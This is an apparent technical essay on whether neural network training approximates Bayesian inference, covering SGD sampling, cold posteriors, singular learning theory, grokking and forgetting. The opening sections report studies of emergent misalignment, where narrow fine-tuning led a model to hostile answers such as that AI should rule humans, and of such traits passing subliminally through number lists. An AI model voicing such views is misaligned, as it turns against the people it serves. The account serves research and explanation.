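Sometimes a model seems to infer much more from its training data than the data require. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. One such answer was that AI should rule over humans.

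This is the effect that Marks and colleagues explain as an inference about the character who would write such code. Three other results support their account:

- Researchers at OpenAI compared activations before and after fine-tuning in 2025, and found a direction that is also active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in a misaligned one suppressed them.
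- Betley and colleagues later trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then behaved in other conversations as if it lived in the 19th century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention.
- They also trained a model on 90 harmless personal details, such as a taste for Wagner, that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. The model took on Hitler's identity and views.

The Hitler experiment resembles the one with the hidden cities, because no single detail identifies the person. It is hard to describe what the model did except as identifying the most likely source of the answers. It is still unclear whether training weighs the evidence as Bayes' rule would. The OpenAI researchers restored normal behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples. Someone who had concluded from 6,000 pieces of bad code that a programmer was malicious should not change their mind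 after so few good ones, unless each good example counted for far more than each bad one. The reversal looks more like the discounting of old coin flips than like a posterior based on all the data.

The training data are equally consistent with an assistant that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject alone, but only if training penalises changes on other subjects. The general solution, in which behaviour on other subjects changes too, reached a low loss with a smaller change to the weights. A Bayesian could call this a prior in favour of general characters, but it could equally reflect which changes gradient training makes easily. So far nobody has written down the prior in advance and tested it.

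### A trait in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is much harder to explain as inference from what the data mean. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Other preferences passed from teacher to student in the same way. Emergent misalignment did too, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

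The effect largely vanished when the teacher and student came from different model families. The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could pass on traits to each other but apparently started from the same weights. The effect also disappeared when the numbers were in the student's prompt instead of its training data. These results suggest that the lists don't mean "owl", since any capable model should be able to pick up such a meaning.

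A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let teacher and student both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training change them by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input $x$, the teacher's outputs then change by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to imitate the teacher on $x$ under squared error, its weights change by about $\eta\,J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

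$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\,\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever $x$ is about. If $\Delta$ increased the teacher's preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers will tend to increase the student's preference for owls too. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives, so the overlap is not guaranteed to be positive. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this result and demonstrated it on handwritten digits, where a student learned to recognise more than half of the digits by imitating a few extra outputs of its teacher on images of pure noise. The proof covers only one small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, while the students of the owl-loving model took many steps on sampled numbers.

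One could still call this inference in a statistical sense. The teacher with the owl preference must produce slightly different numbers from the original model, so someone who could calculate the probability of each list under both models could, given enough lists, tell which model had generated them. But the latent variable is then a change in one particular network, which the student picks up because its starting weights respond to training as the teacher's did. Someone who explains fine-tuning only by asking what kind of author would have written the data would not predict that what a student learns from the data depends on its starting weights.

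### Do large models converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. If what a model learns depends so much on its starting weights, we might instead expect separately trained models to represent the world in different ways.

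Huh and colleagues' main evidence compares language models with image models. They took about a thousand pictures with captions, and found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image model's activations and each caption's ten nearest in a language model's. They measured how much the two sets overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was greater for better language models. The highest score was only about 0.16, although chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether such a score reflects real agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement.

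They also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. In the ideal case where images and text each preserve all the information about the same events, contrastive learners should arrive at the same similarities between those events. Captions are far from that ideal because they omit most of what a picture shows.

Nielsen and colleagues' proof about models with nearly equal predictions and Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks weaken the general argument by showing that good performance alone does not guarantee convergence. Convergence may still happen in practice.

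In 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity between networks' representations rise simply because the networks get wider or deeper, even if the representations have nothing in common. After they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The representations still had similar close neighbours for each item, but the distances between items no longer matched. Large models may therefore all place a picture of a dog near other dogs but differ in how they arrange the data overall.

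The geometry shared by a model's activations and outputs need not come from the hidden causes of the data. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the seven possible answers lie on a loop in calendar order. The model's output probabilities also lie on such a loop because, outside its top answer, the model gives most of the probability to neighbouring days. Distances along the two loops correlate at 0.99. When the researchers moved the activations along the loop, the answer passed through the days in order, but when they moved them in a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days.

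This model therefore uses the loop to answer. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute such shapes to the statistics of the training text, in which nearby days appear in similar contexts. Any model trained on enough of that text could learn the same loop, whether or not it had inferred anything about the process that produced the text.

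## Comparisons of trained weights with the Bayesian posterior

Although nobody has written down a prior for a large language model, researchers can choose one for the weights of a small network, work out the posterior given the training data and compare it with the networks that gradient training produces. With $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data, Bayes' rule is

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

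The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is high when a network with weights $w$ assigns high probabilities to the correct training answers. For the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is the total loss on the training set. The prior $p(w)$ is usually a normal distribution centred on zero, similar to the one used to draw the starting weights. The posterior predictive averages over all possible networks, so a single trained network can at best resemble one random draw from the posterior.

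### From weights to functions

The prior probability of a function $f$ is the total prior probability of all the settings of the weights that compute it:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_w = f]\;p(w)\,dw,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if weights $w$ compute $f$ and 0 otherwise.

A prior that looks uninformative over weights can strongly favor some functions over others. Suppose a network has a single unit, which receives a number $x$ and outputs yes if $ax+b$ is above zero, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Of the eight possible sets of outputs for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the two constant ones (always yes and always no) get 85% of the prior probability. Two others (yes, no, yes and no, yes, no) get none, because the unit can't compute them.

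Suppose the training data consist of a single example, in which the answer for 1 is yes. The table compares the posterior with gradient training that starts from the prior, takes small steps and stops as soon as the answer is right.

| Answers for 1, 2 and 3 | Prior | Posterior | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 43% | 85% | 68% |
| Yes, no, no | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Yes, yes, no | 2% | 5% | 2% |
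| All others | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the random starts already give the right answer, and training does not change them. In the other half, each step raises $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts until the answer for 1 becomes correct. Those runs end just past the point where $a+b=0$, and they split evenly between the first two rows. The three functions have the same order of probability under gradient training as under Bayes' rule, but the probabilities differ by a factor of up to three. With the usual loss, continuing to train after the answer is first correct would eventually move every run into the first row, while the posterior probability of that row would stay at 85%.

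### Counting how often training finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison on real data. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They ran the training a million times from random starts, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 further images, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions. They then counted how often each function came up.

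They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, because almost no networks with randomly drawn weights would fit the data. As the hidden layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any set of images approach a joint normal distribution. If the labels are treated as numbers with normal noise, the posterior then has an exact formula, and they drew a million samples from it. The more common cross-entropy loss required a further approximation, and the estimates agreed less closely with the trained networks.

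In the main experiment, 913 functions appeared in both the training runs and the Bayesian samples. They accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each. A common function's probability under training typically differed from its Bayesian probability by less than a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only about $10^{-30}$. The correlation was also strong for photographs of clothing and reasonable for film reviews and ionosphere measurements. The experiments included several architectures and variants of SGD.

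Part of this agreement is less surprising than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues report that some images are much harder than others and that errors on different images are nearly independent. The probability of a function is then roughly a product of 100 simpler probabilities, so if the same images are hard for two methods, the methods will agree on most functions. But methods with similar average errors don't always find the same functions. They also tried the neural tangent kernel, an idealised model of gradient descent with tiny steps in very wide networks. Its average error, 1.7%, was between those of the Gaussian process (1.6%) and SGD (1.9%), yet the functions it found covered only 66% of the SGD runs.

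SGD matched the Bayesian posterior much less closely when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. SGD's average error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. They suggest that with noisy labels, the differences in prior probability are too small to outweigh the details of optimisation. Those details had some effect even with clean labels. A posterior does not depend on batch size, but with one variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the error from 1.1% to 2.7%.

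The Gaussian process itself is a larger limitation. It compares images using a similarity measure that the architecture fixes in advance, and it never learns new features. The experiment therefore can't show whether training produces the internal representations that a Bayesian would choose, even where the outputs agree.

Joar Skalse, who worked on the study, argues from such results that networks generalise mainly because of how their architecture maps weights to functions, and that SGD adds only a secondary bias. In Skalse's account, among the functions that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the space of weights than those that don't, and SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to the space they take up. Skalse's informal reason for the difference in space is that if many settings of the weights compute the same function, many of the weights must be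 redundant, so the function should have a short description. The claim about SGD depends on the starting distribution, since training from all-zero weights would not resemble random sampling.

The digit experiments support this as an explanation of why networks generalise at all, but less well as an account of what a given training run will learn, because changing the batch size alone more than doubled the error.

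### When noisy training would sample the posterior

Gradient training can be turned into a posterior sampler by adding the right noise. In Langevin dynamics, each step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla U(w_{\text{old}}) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi,$$

where $U(w) = -\log p(D\mid w) - \log p(w)$ and $\xi$ is fresh standard normal noise for every weight. With small steps and enough time, the weights visit each region in proportion to $e^{-U/T}$. At a temperature $T$ of 1, this is the posterior.

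The random batches in SGD also add noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if this noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point. With a constant learning rate, SGD moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to choose the settings so that this bouncing approximates a posterior. However, *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that batch noise in real networks has its own structure.

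Another obstacle is the time needed to sample from the posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training does this "likely false for real-world neural networks", partly because even Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to explore the weights. Removing the noise doesn't solve the problem. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that training without noise can get stuck near its starting point, whereas training with vanishingly small noise eventually escapes if given unlimited time, so the two can end in different places.

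### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported a result that seemed to count against Bayesian inference over weights altogether. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), they sampled the posteriors of popular networks and found that the samples' averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. Predictions improved considerably when they sharpened the posterior:

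$$p_T(w\mid D) \propto \big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}, \qquad T<1.$$

A temperature of 1/2 counts all the evidence twice. In the two-coin game, the odds for coin A after heads, heads, tails would rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and its probability from 0.80 to 0.94. Bayes' rule counts the evidence only once, so the cold posterior effect needed an explanation.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. Augmentation effectively supplies more data than the likelihood counts, so a sharper posterior may be reasonable. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with any one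 of these three factors alone. Curation means that the makers of a dataset keep only clear examples, which makes each label more reliable than the likelihood assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it doesn't fit the training data closely enough.

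In most of these explanations, the problem is the prior or likelihood that researchers chose, not Bayes' rule itself. A normal prior with a standard likelihood is only a convenient guess about how photographs are labeled, so the posterior predictive need not give the best predictions. Cold posteriors are therefore good evidence that an exact posterior can predict badly when the model is wrong, but weak evidence that SGD improves on Bayesian inference in general.

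### Sampling the posterior at great expense

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to study posteriors more accurately. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. It repeatedly gives the particle a random push, tracks its motion for a long time and records where it ends up. With unlimited time, the recorded positions are samples from the exact posterior.

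On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each sample took about 70,000 steps, and every step used all 40,960 training images. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. The table compares HMC's averaged predictions with those of methods that need less computation. Distance is the average total variation distance from HMC's probabilities. The HMC row compares one run with the other two, which shows how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone.

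| Method | Accuracy | Same top answer as HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Langevin sampling with batches | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

Averaging 50 separately trained networks is the fairest test of SGD as a sampler, since even a perfect draw from the posterior would differ from the average of many draws. This average comes fairly close to the posterior. Its top answer differs from HMC's on 8.5% of the photographs, while one HMC run differs from the others on 6%. Part of the gap may come from averaging only 50 networks. The average does about as well as Langevin sampling with batches, a method designed to approximate the posterior.

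HMC lost its advantage on blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs. One possible reason is that a posterior leaves weights random wherever the training data do not constrain them. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it do not affect the likelihood, so they keep their prior distribution. Noise in that pixel can then disturb the prediction.

HMC beat SGD on ordinary test images and failed to do so only on corrupted ones. Lucius Bushnaq argues in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that the sampler must have missed the posterior, because SGD could not generalise better than Bayesian updating, the best possible way to use data. This misdescribes the result on ordinary images, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee better performance on corrupted images, because they come from a different distribution.

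Bushnaq's criticism of the sampling is stronger. To check their sampler, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between HMC runs with the variation within them. The two were similar for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 but very different for some of the weights, so the runs were exploring different regions of weight space. Bushnaq suspects that the runs jumped between regions too readily and spent too little time in the largest ones, where the simplest functions should be.

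A sampler can miss some regions of weight space without biasing its predictions, because some regions are copies of others. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. Still, agreement between runs can't rule out a bias they share. Izmailov and colleagues accept that regions their sampler never found could hold most of the posterior.

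### Why a posterior might favour simple solutions

Bushnaq's claim about large regions draws on singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, explained it to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Classical statistics assumes that any change in a model's parameters changes its predictions. This is false for neural networks, because their weights can always move in some directions without changing the output. This is called degeneracy, and some solutions have more of it than others.

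The learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how degenerate a solution is. Take a region around a solution, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the prior probability of the weights there whose average loss is within $\epsilon$ of the region's minimum. For small $\epsilon$, $V(\epsilon)$ is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. Murfet gives the example of a model with ten weights whose loss near a solution is a sum of squares. If all ten weights appear in the sum, each must be within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of its best value, so $V$ shrinks as $\epsilon^5$ and $\lambda$ is 5. If only eight appear, the other two can vary without changing the loss, and $\lambda$ is 4. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate solution, which is simpler in the sense that fewer weights need precise values.

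With $n$ training examples, weights whose average loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum have a negligible likelihood. If the region's lowest average loss is $L$, its share of the posterior is therefore roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

The posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose the solution with $\lambda=4$ has a loss 0.01 nats per example higher than the one with $\lambda=5$. With 100 examples, the simpler solution is about 37 times as probable. They are equally probable at about 650 examples, and with 2,000 the more accurate solution is more than 200,000 times as probable. So a Bayesian learner can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a complex one as data accumulate.

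All of this concerns the posterior. Murfet told Filan that the step from there to SGD still lacks a rigorous justification, although training small language models does show distinct stages. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to supply the missing step. They observe that late in training, the weights spread out more slowly than in an ordinary random walk, and they model this as diffusion through a porous material. If the weights settle into a steady state within a small region, its density is

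$$p_s(w) \propto e^{-\gamma L(w)/D_\xi}.$$

Here $L(w)$ is the average training loss, $\gamma$ is a constant, and $D_\xi$, which depends on $\lambda$, describes how freely the weights move in that region. The likelihood for $m$ examples would give $e^{-mL(w)}$ instead. With $\gamma=1$, SGD therefore weights the training loss as if there were $1/D_\xi$ examples. The result is a posterior whose temperature varies with how accessible each region is.

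Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that this explains the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found, but it seems too weak to do so. The formula describes where the weights settle within one region after long training with large batches, whereas Mingard and colleagues stopped training at the first success and counted which functions it had reached. Mingard and colleagues' analogy with evolution fits better. A random search tends to reach common structures first because there are more ways to reach them, and this doesn't require a steady state.

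Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, which applies even if learning is exactly Bayesian. The free energy formula becomes accurate as the number of examples grows while the network stays fixed. In the worst case, the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights, and networks have many weights. The degeneracy must also be exact, since even a slight dependence on a supposedly free weight changes the prediction for unlimited data.

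One of Vaintrob's examples is a model that learns to reproduce a large matrix as a product of two others. The theory makes a distinctive prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate components) are zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, the singular values fall gradually, roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$ for the $i$th largest, with $\alpha$ around 0.3 to 0.5. At $\alpha=0.4$, the thousandth value is 6% of the first, so there is no clear gap. Vaintrob reports that the theory gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy in this case.

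Murfet accepts that the terms the formula leaves out could matter in real systems, and that only experiments can settle this. Vaintrob values many of the measurements inspired by the theory. The theory gives a good reason to expect a posterior to favor simple solutions, but its formula does not yet reliably predict how strong this effect is in a large network.

### Exact inference with the wrong prior

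Even if training sampled the posterior perfectly, a network might not recover the latent structure behind its data. Suppose the true rule for the single unit from the earlier example is that odd numbers get a yes and even numbers get a no. After the unit learns yes for 1 and no for 2, the only remaining function with any prior probability gives no for 3. Exact Bayesian inference with this prior therefore assigns probability 1 to no for 3, although the correct answer is yes.

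Larger networks can compute far more functions, but they still favour some functions over others. Skalse gives the example of copying a string of bits, which is about as simple as a rule can be. An ordinary feedforward network trained to copy binary numbers, but shown only odd ones, does not reliably copy even numbers. The last bit was 1 in every training example, so always outputting 1 for that bit fits the data as well as copying it does.

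Choosing a different prior for the weights may not help much. Izmailov and colleagues tried three priors on a dataset of film reviews and got accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. They conclude that a network's architecture has more influence than the prior over its weights on which functions it favours. If they are right, a Bayesian neural network is likely to find the true structure from limited data only when its architecture makes that structure easy to express.

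More data will not always correct the prior either. The posterior odds between the two programs that painted the grey squares stay equal to the prior odds, however many images there are. If a network encodes either size and brightness or the rotated pair in a linear layer, a normal prior with the same variance for every weight favours neither encoding, because rotating the weights does not change their prior density.

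## Observations of how learning unfolds during training

A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the number of passes through the data, the order of the examples, or the starting weights. Gradient training can depend on all three, so observing networks as they learn is another way to test how closely training resembles inference. Any differences need careful interpretation, because a Bayesian learner with an unusual prior, or too little time to finish the calculation, could show some of them too.

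### Strong patterns before weak ones

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the learning dynamics exactly for a simple network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. They split the relationship between the network's inputs and outputs into separate patterns. In a dataset of living things and their properties, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The strength $s$ of a pattern is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.

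Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering with each other. Each pattern then has its own weight $a$ in the first layer and $b$ in the second, and the network reproduces the pattern with strength $ab$. The loss for that pattern is $\frac12(s-ab)^2$, so under small gradient steps the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

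If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product $u=ab$ follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

Starting from a small value $u_0$, the network reaches half of the pattern's true strength after a time

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

Because of the factor $1/s$, a pattern ten times weaker takes roughly ten times as long, though the logarithm reduces this a little. If $u_0$ is one millionth, a pattern of strength 1 reaches the halfway point at $t=6.9$ and a pattern of strength 0.1 reaches it at $t=57.6$, which is 8.3 times as long. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was also a reasonable approximation for small random starting weights and for a nonlinear network on the same task.

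The delay comes from the network's two layers, not from weaker evidence. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both start near zero, so they grow slowly at first. In a network with a single layer, the weight for each pattern would follow $dw/dt = s-w$ and reach the halfway point at $t=0.7$, whatever the value of $s$. Exact inference also learns the same fraction of every pattern's true strength. With a standard normal prior, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ examples with uncorrelated inputs, the posterior mean for a pattern is on average $s\,n/(n+\sigma^2)$.

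In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) trained a two-layer network by SGD on one regression task. It took about nine times as long to learn a pattern that was 50 times weaker. The factor was probably below 50 because the starting weights were not tiny. An LSTM already trained by gradient descent on many such tasks learned each new one from the examples in its input. It took only 1.05 times as long to learn the weaker pattern, and needed about a thousandth as many examples as the two-layer network. Exact Bayesian regression also learned all the patterns together, so the trained LSTM behaved like Bayesian inference here, while gradient training itself did not. When Rabinowitz trained the same LSTM design on only one task, it learned the stronger patterns first, as the two-layer network had, so the architecture does not explain the difference.

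A Bayesian learner could also learn strong patterns first if the data were noisy and its prior assigned a high probability to most patterns being absent. The error in an estimated strength shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting a pattern ten times weaker takes 100 times as many examples. But the weaker patterns would lag only while evidence was still accumulating. Rabinowitz's task had so little noise that a handful of examples was enough to reveal both patterns.

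Changing only the training algorithm can also change the order in which patterns are learned. Muon is an optimiser that developers have adopted for its speed, including for the language model DeepSeek-V4. It rescales each update to a matrix of weights so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version learns all patterns at the same speed. A pattern of strength $s$ is complete after a time proportional to $\sqrt s$, so the weakest patterns are complete first. A pattern ten times weaker takes about a third as long, instead of ten times as long.

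Learning patterns one at a time, however, may help a network infer structure. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four numbers into four outputs. The numbers came in seven codes, and there were seven output channels. The network saw only 14 of the 49 pairings of code and channel during training. When trained with SGD, it also gave the right outputs for the other 35. When trained with the simplified Muon, which learns all the patterns at once, it fitted the training pairings perfectly but did poorly on the rest. SGD found the structure that the pairings shared, apparently because it built up its solution one pattern at a time. According to Simon and colleagues, small starting weights, extra layers, noisier batches and penalties on large weights all strengthen this tendency.

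### Simple statistics before complex ones

Nonlinear networks seem to follow a similar order on real data. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied which features of the data a network uses, and made three imitations of the CIFAR-10 photographs to do so. The crudest matched only the average image of each class and the covariances between pixels. The other two came from image generators of increasing quality and also captured more complex statistics.

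They then trained copies of one network from the same starting weights, one on the real photographs and one on each imitation, and tested them all on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the copy trained on the crudest imitation did about as well as the one trained on real photographs. The copies trained on the better imitations did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Part of this order may reflect missing evidence. At 128 images per step, a network has trained on only 6,400 of the 50,000 photographs after 50 steps, and an ideal learner would also have learned less about complex statistics by that point. But missing evidence can't explain all of the delay. After 1,000 steps, the network had gone through the dataset two and a half times, and it still did no better on new photographs than a copy trained on imitations.

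In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted the images of one class so that their averages and covariances matched those of another class. The share of these images that one type of network assigned to the second class peaked early in training at more than 40%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, the networks relied less on these simple statistics.

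The same order appeared in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models first became good at predicting random text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens, and then text that also preserved the frequencies of pairs. Both abilities then declined for a while, before the models learned to pick up such statistics from the context. Different random seeds produced almost the same curves.

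Belrose and colleagues offer an explanation for this by writing the expected loss as a series of terms, one for each order of statistic. Near the start of training, the terms for averages and covariances should account for most of the loss, so gradient steps reduce those first. A statistician with limited time might also fit the averages before the finer details. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that training instead favours whatever patterns are most common in the data, and that in nature these happen to be simple. They also mention OpenFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. Its predictions early in training look like flattened versions of its final ones, as if it learned the three dimensions of space one after another. Nobody has shown that existing theories of simplicity bias would have predicted this.

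### Grokking

Power and colleagues first reported the long delay between memorising examples of division modulo 97 and solving new ones in 2022. A small transformer trained on half of all the problems answered nearly all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

No new evidence arrives between the thousandth training step and the millionth, so a Bayesian posterior would be the same at both. It would also strongly favour the rule of modular addition over arbitrary answers. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 addition problems modulo 113, or 30%. If the answers were arbitrary, each would have a probability of 1/113, and the whole list about $2^{-26{,}000}$. Under the rule, the list has a probability of 1. A Bayesian who gave the rule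 a prior probability of only $2^{-1000}$ would still be practically certain of it after seeing the answers.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what their network had learned. It represents each number as an angle on several circles. To add $a$ and $b$, it combines their sines and cosines, and it scores each possible answer $c$ by a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right),$$

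where $k$ is a different whole number for each circle. Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the correct answer. The network memorised the training problems first. The circular method then developed gradually while performance on new problems was still poor, much like the hidden progress on sparse parity. Performance jumped only at the end, as the network shed its memorised answers.

Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, helps to explain the switch. Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that a network can learn to memorise quickly but needs large weights to do so. The general method develops more slowly but gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising each extra example requires larger weights, while the general method needs no increase. They predicted that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising if its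 training continued on a small enough part of the data, and their experiments confirmed this.

This explanation has a natural Bayesian reading. Weight decay acts partly like a prior for small weights, so the general method is the more probable solution, but training takes a long time to reach it. On this view, grokking is slow computation, and the final network is the one that Bayesian inference would favor. This accounts well for where training ends, but it also means that for most of the run, a network that fits its data perfectly is far from the conclusion those data support. Singular learning theory predicts a different kind of abrupt change, which occurs in a posterior as the number of examples grows, whereas here that number is fixed.

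Weight decay is not essential either. Tanishq Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attributed the delay to networks first fitting the data with little change to their internal features, and learning useful features only later. Simon and colleagues call these two regimes lazy and rich, and explain that scaling down a network's output pushes it towards the rich one. In 2025, Prieto and colleagues found that a computational limit, rounding error, had prevented some networks from grokking without weight decay. Once such a network fits its training data, its raw scores keep growing until the computer rounds the remaining error to zero, and learning stops. With a version of the output function that avoids this, the networks generalised without weight decay.

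### Forgetting

If the weights determine the probability of each example independently, the posterior after two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ is

$$p(w\mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2\mid w)\,p(D_1\mid w)\,p(w),$$

and swapping the datasets changes nothing. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that networks behave very differently. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, and then the 17 that include a 2. As the network learned the second set, it lost the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

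A model with a single weight shows why the order of training examples matters. The weight $p$ is the forecast probability of heads, and each toss moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the result, which is a gradient step on the squared error. A toss from $k$ steps ago has $(1-\eta)^k$ times the influence of the latest one. With $\eta=0.01$ and a starting forecast of 0.5, 100 heads followed by 100 tails lead to a forecast of 0.30, and the same tosses in the opposite order lead to 0.70. A Bayesian who starts out considering every bias equally likely forecasts 0.50 in both cases.

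A constant step size could amount to an assumption that the world gradually changes, as could language models' discounting of old flips. Large language models do retain recent data better. Biderman and colleagues describe how researchers predicted that a model would memorise more of the data it was trained on late in training, at first found no such effect, and later confirmed it with better methods. Other work they cite found that models gradually forget earlier data unless they are trained on it again.

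But an assumption of drift would always give more weight to recent data, and the earliest data sometimes has more influence on networks. Achille and colleagues found in 2019 that if a network is trained on degraded images early on, some of the damage is permanent, even after long training on good ones. According to work that Biderman and colleagues cite, language models are also most receptive to new text 10% to 20% of the way through training. One prior about a changing world is unlikely to produce all of these effects.

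A better defence is that training forgets because it passes on too little of the posterior. After the first task, ordinary training keeps one setting of the weights and no record of which weights the task depends on. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added such a record. They approximated the posterior after the first task by a normal distribution around the trained weights $w^*$ and used it as the prior for the second task, so that the loss became

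$$L_2(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

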